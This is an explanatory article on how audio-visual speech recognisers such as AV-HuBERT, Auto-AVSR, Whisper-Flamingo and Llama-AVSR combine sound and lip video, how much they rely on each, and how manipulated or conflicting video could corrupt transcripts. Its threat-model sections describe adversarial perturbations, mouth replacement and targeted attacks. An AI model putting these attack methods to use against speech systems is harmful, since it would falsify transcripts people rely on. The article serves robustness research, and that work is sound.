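# Adversarial robustness of audio-visual speech models to manipulated video and conflicting sound and picture

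## What is audio-visual speech recognition, and how can its input be manipulated?

Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) is the automatic transcription of speech from both the sound of a voice and video of the speaker's mouth. Recognisers that use sound alone work well in a quiet room but badly in a crowded one. Noise doesn't affect the video, so a model that also reads lips has a second source for the same words. Video meetings, talks and interviews already provide both sound and video, and *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) lists them among the natural uses of AVSR.

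Because an audio-visual model also uses video, a person who can alter the picture but not the sound, by editing a file or tampering with a video stream, may be able to change the transcript. How much they can change it depends on fusion, the step at which the model combines what it extracted from sound and from video, and on whether the training data included any mouth movements that did not match the speech.

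### Why lips help, and why they are ambiguous

A camera shows only some of the body parts that produce speech, but the lips, jaw, teeth and sometimes the tip of the tongue are often enough to tell where in the mouth a consonant forms. The mouth can also start moving before the sound begins. Lin and Harte (2024), in *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, cite a recording of the word "drive" in which the mouth opens for the "d" 400 milliseconds before the voice starts. When two people talk at once, the lips also show which voice belongs to the person on screen, which the mixed soundtrack alone cannot show.

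Lip-reading is difficult because many sounds share a lip shape. A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, and a viseme is a class of phonemes that look alike on the lips. "Pat", "bat" and "mat" all start with the lips pressed together and then parting. The vocal folds vibrate for "b" and "m", and air escapes through the nose for "m", but a camera records neither. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives "f" and "v", and "sh" and "ch", as further pairs that can't be told apart from a single frame. Surrounding words usually help, as when "the dog" follows the verb and makes "pat" more likely than "bat", but not always. One widely used test collection contains both "million" and "billion", as *Pushing the boundaries of audiovisual word recognition using Residual Networks and LSTMs* (2018) points out, and a newsreader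 can say either in the same sentence.

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) add in *Dr. SHAP-AV* that video arrives at a lower rate than sound, and that models trained on both learn more quickly from the sound, which leaves the visual part of the model with a weaker training signal.

### Word errors, noise levels and test sets

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER): substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words spoken.

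$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says "place red at C zero again" and the model writes "place bread at zero again soon". The model has replaced "red" with "bread", dropped "C" and added "soon", which is three errors in six spoken words, or a WER of 50%. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. If the model writes seven wrong words for a three-word utterance, the WER is 233%. WER also gives every word the same weight. Writing "billion" for "million" counts as one error, just like writing "a" for "the", so an attack that changes the one figure that matters in a long recording barely changes the WER.

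Noise levels come as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. Researchers often test with "babble", a mix of many voices, or with pink noise, a steady hiss that is stronger at low frequencies.

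Research in this field repeatedly uses four English datasets. *Auto-AVSR* (2023), which introduced one of the recognisers described below, gives the sizes of the first two, and *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (2016) describes the other two.

- LRS2 holds 144,482 clips of running speech from BBC television, about 225 hours, with a test set of half an hour.
- LRS3 holds 151,819 clips from TED and TEDx talks, 439 hours, with a test set of just under an hour.
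- LRW holds up to 1,000 recordings of each of 500 single words, also from BBC television.
- GRID holds 1,000 short sentences from each of 34 speakers, all on one fixed pattern and with a vocabulary of 51 words.

The way LRS3 came about matters for manipulated video. Afouras, Chung and Zisserman (2018), in *LRS3-TED*, ran a separate network over the footage to check which face's lip movements fitted the sound, and threw a clip out as a voice-over if none did. A model that learns from such data meets almost no lips that contradict the voice, unless its designers put some in. (The official LRS3 downloads had gone by July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *LRS3-TED* mirror, which lacks about an eighth of the pre-training clips but has the whole test set.)

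On LRS3, speech recognition is much more accurate from sound than from video. In *Omni-AVSR*, Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to work from audio, video or both. Its word error rate was 1.2% from clean audio, 26.8% from silent video and 1.0% from the two together.

### From a clip to a transcript

A six-second clip at 25 frames a second has 150 frames. Software finds the face and crops each frame to a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the mouth, which removes the eyes, the hands and the slide behind the speaker. The sound, at 16,000 samples a second, is 96,000 numbers. Some models use this waveform directly, while others first convert it to a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment.

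*Auto-AVSR* (2023) uses a convolutional network to turn the mouth crops into one list of features per frame. The network's first layer spans five consecutive frames, so it responds to movement as well as shape. Another network reduces the waveform to the same rate, 25 feature lists a second. Each sequence then passes through 12 layers that combine convolution with attention, which lets every position in a sequence draw on every other. The resulting features for each frame also carry information about what came before and after it, so a model can use context to choose between "pat" and "bat".

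The model then fuses the audio and visual features, and a decoder generates the transcript one fragment at a time from a vocabulary of 5,000 word fragments. Each prediction depends on the fused features and the fragments already generated, so an early mistake can cause errors in later words.

### Four ways of joining sound and picture

AV-HuBERT, Shi and colleagues' model, joins the audio and video streams early. A convolutional network processes the lip video and a single linear layer processes the sound. The model concatenates the two sets of features for each frame and passes them to one large transformer, an attention-based network with 24 layers in the bigger version, so nearly all the processing works on both streams together. The model first trains on video without transcripts, where stretches of the input are hidden and it predicts which cluster of speech-like features belongs in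 each gap.

AV-HuBERT's designers expected sound to dominate because it maps onto words more easily than lip movements do, so they used modality dropout. For each training sequence, the model receives both streams with a fixed probability; otherwise, zeros replace all of the sound or all of the video. The designers also replaced parts of the video with other real mouth footage, so that the model had to identify the substituted frames and infer what belonged there. Of these four designs, this comes closest to training on false lip movements, but it was used only in pre-training. When Shi, Hsu and Mohamed later tuned AV-HuBERT to transcribe speech from both streams, they used neither masking nor modality dropout.

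Auto-AVSR combines the audio and video streams late, after each has passed through its own full encoder. A small two-layer network then compresses both outputs into one list of 768 features. The network's weights stay fixed after training, and no part of it explicitly estimates whether the video should be used. Because the network is nonlinear, the video's influence can still vary from clip to clip, but only in ways learned during training.

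Whisper-Flamingo starts from Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of sound. Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Whisper-Flamingo*, froze a version of Whisper that they had tuned on speech from the test domain, and inserted new layers into its decoder. With $x$ for the decoder's current state and $v$ for the visual features, the first part of each new layer computes

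$$x' = x + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x),\, v)$$

where LN rescales the state and Attn looks up relevant visual features. The number $\alpha$ is a gate. It starts at zero, and since $\tanh(0)=0$ the model at first behaves exactly like the sound-only recogniser. Training then opens the gate as far as the video proves useful. A second gate controls the small feed-forward network that follows. Neither gate reacts to the clip in hand: once training ends, $\alpha$ has the same value for a sharp picture of a mouth and for a black screen. Only the attention term can respond to the difference.

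The same paper compares ways of adding video to a medium-sized Whisper. With babble at 0 dB, the WER was 12.6% for sound alone, 10.0% with early fusion, 7.0% with gated attention and 16.5% with late fusion. Late fusion was also slightly worse than sound alone on clean sound (2.1% against 1.9%). The video was unaltered, so the result shows that poor fusion can make a transcript worse even when the picture is correct. Late fusion can still work well, as it does in Auto-AVSR, which was trained on far more video.

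Llama-AVSR uses a general language model to transcribe speech. Cappellazzo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Strong Audio-Visual Speech Recognition Learners*, used Whisper's encoder for the sound and AV-HuBERT's for the lips, and trained small connecting layers to turn their outputs into tokens, the units a language model processes. A six-second clip yields about 75 audio tokens and 75 video tokens. These go into Llama 3.1 along with a written instruction to transcribe speech and video to text, and the model generates the transcript as it would any other reply. The system has no dedicated fusion layer, so the balance between sound and lips depends on attention inside the language model. Within the language model, the researchers trained only small add-on modules.

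Work on this last design continues. In *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier systems for converting sound and video separately or mixing them only shallowly, and propose aligning the two more tightly before the language model processes them.

### Kinds of manipulated video

The least visible manipulation is optimised noise, also called an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to many pixels computed to make the model err. A perturbation budget limits how much each pixel's value can change, so that a person watching the clip notices little or nothing.

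A cruder attack replaces the speaker's mouth with one saying other words, either taken from another clip or generated by a lip-synchronisation program. This creates cross-modal conflict, in which sound and video support different answers. In people, such a conflict can change the syllable they hear, which psychologists call the McGurk effect. An attacker cannot use new lip movements to push a word towards another with the same visemes, such as "pat" towards "bat", because the two look the same on the lips.

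A face swap or animated avatar can change the speaker's appearance while keeping the lip movements matched to the audio. A perfect recogniser would return the same transcript, so any new error comes from the unfamiliar look of the mouth, not from lips that show different words.

Covered, frozen or missing frames remove visual information. A hand or microphone can hide the mouth, or a poor connection can drop part of the stream. A frozen frame is more misleading than a blank one because it shows a plausible mouth that stays still while the voice continues. Lin and Harte tested a form of covering by using image inpainting to remove the lips from a third of the frames of each word.

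The last kind of manipulation is on-screen text, such as a false caption. It hardly affects the four recognisers above, because their video input is cropped to the mouth. General audio-visual language models usually take in the whole frame, so they can also use written words as evidence of what someone said.

All of these except optimised noise can occur without an attacker. In dubbed films, the lip movements don't match the words, and video calls often freeze.

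### What an attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit clips and read the results. White-box access can be realistic because AV-HuBERT and Whisper-Flamingo are both published models, and anyone who builds a service on their unchanged weights gives attackers that access. To attack a closed system, an attacker can compute a perturbation on a public model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

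Attacks also differ in their goals. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, separate untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong output, from targeted ones, which must produce an output the attacker chose. In their survey's summary table of adversarial methods, all but three entries attack audio-only systems, and those results may not carry over to an attacker who controls only the picture.

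How hard it is to make a model output a sentence the attacker has chosen depends on the test set. GRID's sentences follow a fixed pattern in which the second word is one of four colours, and *LipNet* (2016) puts the number of possible sentences at 64,000. An attack that merely replaces the colour with another at random will produce the attacker's chosen colour about one time in three. In the open speech of LRS3, a chosen sentence will almost never appear by chance, so a successful targeted attack there is much stronger evidence that the attacker can control the output.

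### Spoiled transcripts and lost help

Manipulated video can cause errors in a transcript that the sound alone would have got right, or it can take away the help that video gives in noise. The sound-only error rate is the boundary between these two harms, because above it the system would do better without the video. The table gives published word error rates (WERs) on LRS3, in per cent, with unmanipulated video. The rows use different noise recordings and training data, so they should not be used to rank the systems.

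| System | Noise added | Clean, sound only | Clean, with video | Noisy, sound only | Noisy, with video | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | Babble, 0 dB | 1.6 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 5.8 | Shi and colleagues |
| AV-HuBERT | One competing speaker, 0 dB | 1.6 | 1.4 | 37.3 | 2.9 | Shi and colleagues |
| Auto-AVSR | Pink noise, −7.5 dB | 1.0 | 0.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | *Auto-AVSR* |
| Whisper-Flamingo | Babble, 0 dB | 1.1 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 7.2 | Rouditchenko and colleagues |
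| Llama-AVSR | Babble, 0 dB | 1.1 | 0.95 | 12.3 | 4.2 | Cappellazzo and colleagues |

When the sound is clean, video lowers the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who only cancels that benefit has almost no effect, so a large rise in errors on clean speech must mean that the video itself is causing errors. When the noise is a competing speaker, seeing the lips lowers AV-HuBERT's error rate by more than 34 points, so an attacker could do serious harm just by cancelling the benefit, without making the model output any false words the attacker chose.

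Lin and Harte's covered-mouth test is most naturally seen as removing useful visual information. On LRS2, in pink noise at 0 dB, hiding the lips at the start of each word raised Auto-AVSR's word error rate (WER) from 3.5% to 6.1%, and hiding them in the middle raised it to 5.9%. The WERs of two other recognisers, AVEC and AV-RelScore, rose from 15.6% and 13.0% respectively to between 21.5% and 27.0%.

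AV-HuBERT's sound-only baseline comes from a separate version of the model, which the researchers tuned with the visual features set to zero. The version tuned on both sound and video may do worse than this baseline when its video goes blank. Modality dropout removed the video from some examples during pre-training, but the later tuning for transcription always included it. Missing video can therefore do more harm than just removing the benefit that video provided.

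When a second person is speaking in the background, a model uses lip movements partly to pick out whose speech to transcribe. Video of lips that match the background speech might therefore lead it to transcribe the wrong person's words, fluently and without obvious errors. The attacker would then have some control over the transcript, but only over which of the two real utterances it contains.

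## How much do these models rely on the video?

Altering the video would have little effect on a recogniser that barely used it. A model's error rate on clean speech doesn't show how much it relies on the video, since it can reach a 1% error rate by combining the two streams or by ignoring the lips. To measure reliance more directly, researchers can remove one stream and count the extra errors. They can also calculate how much each stream adds to the probability of the words the model wrote, which is called the stream's modality contribution. These methods can give very different results for the same clip.

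### Taking one stream away

For *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo and colleagues removed either all the audio features or all the video features from six trained recognisers during transcription, without retraining them. The six were AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo, Llama-AVSR, Omni-AVSR and Llama-SMoP, a variant of Llama-AVSR. On clean speech, removing the video left the word error rate (WER) close to that of the full system in all six, while removing the audio made the WER ten to a hundred times higher in most of them.

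AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR performed best without sound, and both had been trained on some silent video. The other four had been trained only on audio and video together, and they could hardly transcribe anything from lips alone. Their failure is therefore partly due to the lack of silent video in their training, and it doesn't prove that their visual features hold no useful information.

Removing the video can also overstate how much a model relies on it. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Mandarin recordings, made from across the room, of groups of people chatting at home with a television on. The audio-visual model's error rate, counted per character instead of per word, was 21.14% with complete video and 26.65% with every frame blank, a rise of 5.5 percentage points. But a model built for sound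 alone had an error rate of 25.13%. Seeing the lips therefore accounted for only 4.0 points of the difference, and the other 1.5 came from the audio-visual model's poor handling of blank frames.

Quiet conditions produce the opposite error, an underestimate of how much the model relies on the video. When the voice and lips each clearly indicate the same word, either is enough, so removing the video barely affects accuracy even if the model was using it.

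Lin and Harte measure how much extra noise video of the lips can make up for, without using blank video. They take the WER that a sound-only model reaches at 0 dB SNR, find the noisier level at which the audio-visual version has the same WER, and report the difference in decibels as the effective SNR gain. On LRS2 the gain was 3.7 dB for Auto-AVSR, 4.0 dB for AV-RelScore and 6.1 dB for AVEC. On LRS3 the gains were 2.5, 2.3 and 4.4 dB, respectively.

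Of the three modern systems, Auto-AVSR made the fewest errors at every noise level, and AVEC made the most in noise. Auto-AVSR had trained on 3,448 hours, against 818 for AVEC, so a low error rate can come from extensive training data even if a model makes only modest use of the lips. A 2001 study that Lin and Harte cite found that adding video gave both machines and human listeners a gain of about 6 dB, relative to sound alone at 10 dB. None of the three modern systems gained that much at the same level.

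All these measures depend on how noisy the audio is. In *Beyond the Mouth* (2026), adding features from the lower face raised sentence recognition accuracy by 0.5 percentage points in clean audio and by 7.9 points at 0 dB.

### Dividing the credit

A removal test makes one comparison per stream. Shapley values use every possible comparison. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are pieces of the input, and the payoff $v$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a word it has written. For a player $i$ in the full set of players $F$, the Shapley value is

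$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The sum is over every group $C$ that excludes $i$. The bracket is the change in payoff when $i$ joins $C$, and the fraction weights each change so that every order in which the players could join counts equally.

Suppose there are only two players, the whole soundtrack and the whole video, and the model writes "pat". These are invented values for that word:

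| What the model receives | Log-probability of "pat" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stream | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| Video only | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Sound only | −0.5 | 61% |
| Both | −0.3 | 74% |

With two players each fraction equals one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-0.5+6) + (-0.3+4)\big] = 4.6$$

$$\phi_{\text{video}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-4+6) + (-0.3+0.5)\big] = 1.1$$

The two Shapley values add up to 5.7, the whole rise from −6 to −0.3. The video's share is 19%, but removing the video causes a drop of only 0.2. The video's Shapley value is larger because it averages that 0.2 with the 2.0 that the video would add if there were no sound. The 0.2 is the relevant number for someone who wants to know what happens when a camera fails in a quiet room.

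The average also doesn't show how much the two streams overlap. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that classify image-text pairs, reports this overlap as a separate term. In the example, sound alone adds 5.5 and video alone adds 2.0, but together they add 5.7 rather than 7.5. The interaction term is therefore −1.8, and the ordinary Shapley calculation subtracts half of the 1.8 from each stream. A 19% share for video could mean that the video adds information of its own or that it mostly repeats the sound. A lot of overlap is likely in speech, because the voice and lips carry the same words.

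*Dr. SHAP-AV* uses much smaller players. Each is one short slice of sound or video features, and a six-second clip in Llama-AVSR has about 150 of them. An exact calculation would need $2^{150}$ groups, so the researchers sampled 2,000 and set the features outside each group to zero. A second sampling method gave similar results. They then added up the sizes of the Shapley values over all slices $j$ and all output tokens $t$, and took the part that belongs to sound:

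$$\text{audio share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{audio}} \sum_t |\phi_{j,t}|}{\sum_{j \in \text{all}} \sum_t |\phi_{j,t}|}$$

The video share is what remains after the audio share. The words already written are kept throughout, so the two shares divide only what sound and picture add to the context those words provide.

The measure derives from one that Parcalabescu and Frank devised for image-and-text models in *MM-SHAP*. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the answer being right, because a model can use relevant information from the image or text and still get the answer wrong. For speech, the measure therefore gives an audio share and a video share even when the transcript is badly garbled.

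Because MM-SHAP takes absolute values, opposing effects within the video add to its share instead of cancelling out. Suppose the audio slices have values of +3 and +1, while one video slice adds 1 to the log-probability of a word and another subtracts 1. The video's net effect is zero, but its share is two sixths, or 33%. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) criticises MM-SHAP for this and for its sensitivity to how researchers blank out the missing parts. Random sampling error also tends to inflate the absolute size of small Shapley values, which pulls the shares towards 50% when sound and video have equally many slices. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that smaller samples gave more variable results, especially in heavy noise, so they settled on 2,000.

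### From clean speech to −10 dB

On LRS3, sound supplied about 63% to 73% of the total in clean speech for most of the models. Its share fell as the researchers added babble, but it was still about 38% to 46% at −10 dB.

Whisper-Flamingo's audio share rose from 40% at −10 dB to 66% at 0 dB, then changed little between 0 dB and clean speech. AV-HuBERT's rose more evenly over the whole range. Both shares changed by 30 to 34 points in total, compared with 19 to 25 for the three systems built on a language model.

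The shares that audio and video contribute to a model's output can stay flat even as the video becomes much more useful. Auto-AVSR's audio share stayed near 57% at every noise level, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to the fixed weights of its fusion network. Yet the video helps the model far more in noise, cutting the WER by about 40 points in pink noise at −7.5 dB.

Cappellazzo and colleagues expected the video to dominate at −10 dB, and they interpret the remaining audio share of about 40% as a lasting bias towards sound. They may be right, but the share also counts audio slices that push the model away from the word it eventually wrote, and there could be many of those in heavy babble. An audio share of 40% could therefore mean that the model still extracts some speech from the noise, or that the noise keeps interfering with its predictions.

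For four of the models the researchers repeated the test on LRS2. The table gives the audio share in per cent.

| Noise level | Whisper-Flamingo | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 65.4 | 59.9 | 56.5 |
| 10 dB | 94.5 | 64.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| 5 dB | 94.2 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| 0 dB | 93.1 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.3 |
| −5 dB | 90.2 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| −10 dB | 88.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 | 55.3 |

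Whisper-Flamingo differs from the other models. At −10 dB, its video share was 60% on LRS3 but under 12% on LRS2, probably because its frozen visual encoder had been fine-tuned on LRS3 and not on LRS2, and LRS2 offered less training data to make up the difference. Models with the same design and the same kind of fusion can therefore rely on lips heavily or very little, depending on what data the visual encoder was trained on.

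Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude from the two datasets that the balance between sound and picture is a property of each model's architecture. The results for Auto-AVSR fit that conclusion well, but those for Whisper-Flamingo don't, and there is a smaller discrepancy in Omni-AVSR. On LRS3, Omni-AVSR relied on sound more than the other language-model systems did, which the researchers attribute to its training on several tasks at once, but on LRS2 its audio share was below Llama-AVSR's at every noise level. Finding out how much a deployed recogniser uses the picture would therefore require testing its particular set of weights on footage like what it processes in use.

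### Within a sentence, and across kinds of noise

The balance between audio and video can shift as a model writes its transcript. The researchers took the 20 longest test clips, about six seconds each, and divided each transcript into five parts. On clean speech, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share rose from 65% at the start to 71% at the end, and Omni-AVSR's rose from 63% to 72%. At −10 dB, both shares dipped towards the middle and then climbed well above their starting level. One explanation is that the words already written help the decoder interpret later noisy sound. AV-HuBERT's balance moved by less than three points in either condition. Because the sample is small, the difference between the models is more certain than the exact pattern of change within each transcript.

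Early slices of sound and video contributed mostly to early words, and late slices to late words. A score for how strongly AV-HuBERT's audio slices followed this pattern was 2.90 for clean speech and 1.70 at −10 dB, so noise weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it. The video slices behaved similarly. The experiment didn't include altered video, but if the pattern also holds there, changing the frames of one word should mainly affect that word and its neighbours.

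How much the models relied on the lips depended on the type of noise as well as its level. Babble increased this reliance more than music, environmental sounds or other speech did. Speech was also harder to transcribe in babble. At −10 dB the WER was between 26.3% and 40.9% in babble, compared with between 2.6% and 7.8% with music or environmental sounds.

Across all 1,321 LRS3 test clips, the effect of clip length on audio share varied by model. Whisper-Flamingo's audio share fell from 75% in the shortest clips to 69% in the longest on clean speech, and from 42% to 33% in noise. Omni-AVSR's audio share rose slightly with length. AV-HuBERT's share fell with length on clean speech and rose slightly in noise.

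The audio share had little relation to transcript accuracy. With clips grouped by the number of errors in their transcripts, Omni-AVSR's audio share at −10 dB was 45% to 46% in both the best and worst groups, and Whisper-Flamingo's varied between 38% and 45% with no clear trend. So an operator couldn't use the share to tell whether a particular transcript is wrong.

### Why training favours sound

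A network trained on both audio and video first learns how sound maps to text, and after that it has little left to learn from the video.

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, show how this happens in a simple classifier. One encoder turns the sound into features $\varphi^a$, another turns the video into features $\varphi^v$, and the model adds up the scores they give to each possible answer:

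$$f = W^a\varphi^a + W^v\varphi^v + b$$

Training adjusts both encoders by means of the same error signal. For the correct answer $y$, that signal is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $p_y$ is the probability the model already gives to the correct answer. If the sound has brought $p_y$ up to 0.95, the signal has a size of 0.05. At $p_y = 0.5$ it would be ten times as large. The visual encoder receives the small signal however poor its own features are, and so it stops improving early.

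They tested this on VGGSound, a collection of videos in 309 classes of sound-producing events. The model trained on both streams classified the events best, but its visual encoder, tested by itself, did clearly worse than one trained on video alone. Its audio encoder also did worse than one trained on audio alone, but by a smaller margin. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) describes the same pattern in the training loss, which converges for the audio but stays high for the video. Both papers deal with classification, where the model chooses one label per clip. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of word fragments for each clip, and it usually combines the two streams in a more complicated way than adding them.

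Speech recognisers can also fail to make use of the video. Sterpu, Saam and Harte (2020), in *How to Teach DNNs to Pay Attention to the Visual Modality*, had built a recogniser that matched each moment of sound with the relevant video frames, but on LRS2 it did no better than sound alone. When they also trained the visual encoder to predict lip movements, recognition improved by between 7% and 30%, depending on the noise. The video therefore contained useful information that the recogniser had not learned to use with the ordinary training objective. The same change helped a second recogniser, which had the same problem despite its different fusion design.

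Developers often blank some of the video during training to prepare a model for dropped frames, but this can make the model rely even less on the video. Dai and colleagues did this to every training clip in one version of their Mandarin model. Its error rate fell from 26.65% to 25.91% when all frames were missing at test time, but rose from 21.14% to 23.26% with complete video. Losing the video now raised the error rate by 2.65 points instead of 5.5, because the model got less from the video when it was present. As the researchers blanked a larger proportion of frames, the model's transcripts and internal features became more similar to those of the sound-only model.

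The harm depends on how often frames are blanked in training, and probably on which stream is blanked. When only half the training clips had blanked frames, the error rate with complete video was 21.72%, close to the original. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which blanking the dominant stream reduced the bias. AV-HuBERT, which was trained with modality dropout on both streams, is among the models whose balance between audio and video adapts most to noise. This fits Dai and colleagues' account, although AV-HuBERT differs from the other recognisers in many other ways.

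### What the models learn from lips

A visual encoder may still represent mouth shapes well even if the model makes little use of it. In *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Papadopoulos and Harte (2025) looked for visemes inside the smaller version of AV-HuBERT. They averaged the model's internal features over the middle third of each speech sound, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to label each average as one of 13 visemes or silence.

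Sound helped a good deal even with identifying the shape of the mouth. On features from AV-HuBERT's last layer, the probe was right 69.45% of the time when the model received only video, 84.82% with video and sound in babble at −5 dB, and 93.3% with clean sound.

The gain from adding clean sound varied widely between mouth shapes. For "f" and "v", where the lower lip touches the upper teeth, the probe's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) rose by only about 0.06. It rose by 0.342 for a large group that includes "k", "g", "n" and "l", which the tongue forms mostly out of sight, and by 0.405 for the vowel in "bird", though the test set had few examples of that vowel. Vowels in general gained more than consonants. AV-HuBERT's visual information is thus strongest for the sounds that people can also see best. False lip movements might therefore mislead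 it more easily with an "f" than with a "k", but the study didn't test this. A probe shows only that information is present in the features, and the decoder may use little of it.

Another way to study the visual side is to see which words a model gets wrong when it reads from the lips alone. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte (2026) tested three types of lip-reading model, including versions of Auto-AVSR and AV-HuBERT, on silent clips of 2,189 single English words that human volunteers had already tried to lip-read. The humans had a word error rate (WER) of 83%, and the larger Auto-AVSR model had 65%.

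The models' errors correlated more strongly with how often a word appeared in the training data than with how hard the word is for people to recognize by sight (rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.22, averaged over the models). The models tended to get common words right even when they were hard to see, and to miss rare words that were easy to see. A system built on a language model showed this tendency most strongly, and transcribed the single word "gondola" as "you are not alone".

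Jain and Harte also built a predictor that used no video. It received the first three phonemes of each word and chose the most likely continuation from its training text. It was correct for 41% of the words, compared with 35% for the larger Auto-AVSR and 17% for people. They conclude that lip-reading models depend mainly on language patterns. But the comparison favors the text predictor, because it received the true phonemes, while "p" and "b" look the same on video. The correlations are also moderate, and even 0.35 corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in rank. The lip-reading models were trained on continuous speech, which provides context, so single words put them at a disadvantage. The larger Auto-AVSR also matched 82% of the visemes, compared with 53% for people, which is hard to explain if it had learned little from mouth shapes.

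Lin and Harte found that, without sound, both Auto-AVSR and AVEC made slightly fewer errors on words that people find easy to lip-read. With noisy sound, this correlation disappeared in Auto-AVSR but remained in AVEC, at about −0.15 at both 0 dB and −5 dB. AVEC also had the largest gain from video in decibels. Lin and Harte suggest this is because AVEC's designers trained its encoders to predict text before fusion as well as after it.

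### From contribution to vulnerability

A model with a 60% video share in noise is not necessarily easier to mislead than one with 12%. *Dr. SHAP-AV* measures these shares on clips in which the lip movements match the speech, and it compares the real video with zeros. An attacker would instead supply video in which the lip movements match different words.

In the two-player example, the Shapley values depend on the log-probability of "pat" in four cases: with neither stream, with sound only, with video only and with both. These don't determine its log-probability when the voice says "pat" and the lips say "fat". Of two models with the same audio and video shares on the matching clip, one could give "pat" a log-probability of −0.6 on the conflicting clip and keep the right word, while the other could give it −5 and output "fat". Even a video share of zero would show only that the model treats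 this clip's real frames and blank ones alike.

Models also handle zeros differently. AV-HuBERT's pre-training used zeros to mark a missing stream. Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo may respond to them as unfamiliar input, in which case part of the measured contribution would be an effect of that unfamiliarity. Cappellazzo and colleagues acknowledge that zeros are an imperfect substitute for absent features, but argue that comparisons remain fair because they masked every model in the same way. However, although they used zeros for every model, they inserted them at different points: before fusion in AV-HuBERT and Auto-AVSR, just before the decoder in Whisper-Flamingo, and at the input to the language model in the others.

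Work on another task shows that the video's share on matching input need not hold when the inputs conflict. In *EmoMM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had general multimodal language models judge a speaker's emotion from words, tone of voice and video. The video's Shapley share was 33.3% when all three agreed with the overall emotion and 20.8% when at least one disagreed. However, these shares measure contribution to accuracy, and the two groups contained different clips. If the face was often the misleading part of the conflicting clips, its contribution to accuracy would fall even in a model that took it fully into account. The result is therefore good evidence that the share changes under conflict, but weaker evidence that models ignore the face.

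Models can also switch abruptly from relying on one input to relying on the other. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gave image-and-text models a picture and a contradictory text, and gradually degraded the picture. Accuracy on the picture alone declined slowly, but when the two conflicted, the answers switched sharply from matching the picture to matching the text. If speech recognisers behave like this, the smooth curves from clean speech to −10 dB could hide a noise level at which they suddenly start to follow false lip movements instead of the sound.

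Even untampered video can make recognition less accurate. *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026) tested models on new clips resembling LRS3 and found that almost all of them did better on sound alone. A contribution share cannot reveal this either, because it counts the video's influence whether that favours the right word or the wrong one.

The same arithmetic could still test conflict if the reference were different. Hasić and colleagues, for instance, replace the missing image or text with a generated alternative instead of blanking it. The alternative, together with its counterpart, changes the model's answer. The equivalent for speech would be to replace the real lips with lips that say another word, keep the sign of each contribution, and record which word the model outputs.

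## What does a model transcribe when the lips and the voice disagree?

Psychologists have tested people on conflicting lips and voices since 1976, when McGurk and MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba" onto film of someone saying "ga". Nearly all the adults they tested reported "da", a syllable that was in neither recording. Researchers have since given similar clips to the audio-visual speech model AV-HuBERT, which also often writes something other than "ba". It doesn't always make the same mistakes as people, and results for a single syllable may not hold for a whole sentence.

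### The McGurk effect in people

Speakers must close their lips to say "b". The lips are open in the film of "ga", as they are for "da", and "da" sounds more like "ba" than "ga" does, so "da" fits the picture well and the sound tolerably. The effect almost disappears when the voice says "ga" and the lips say "ba". In *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017) played both pairings to 60 people. With a "ba" voice and "ga" lips, participants reported "ba" on 57% of trials and "da" on 40%. With a "ga" voice and "ba" lips, they reported "ga" on 96%.

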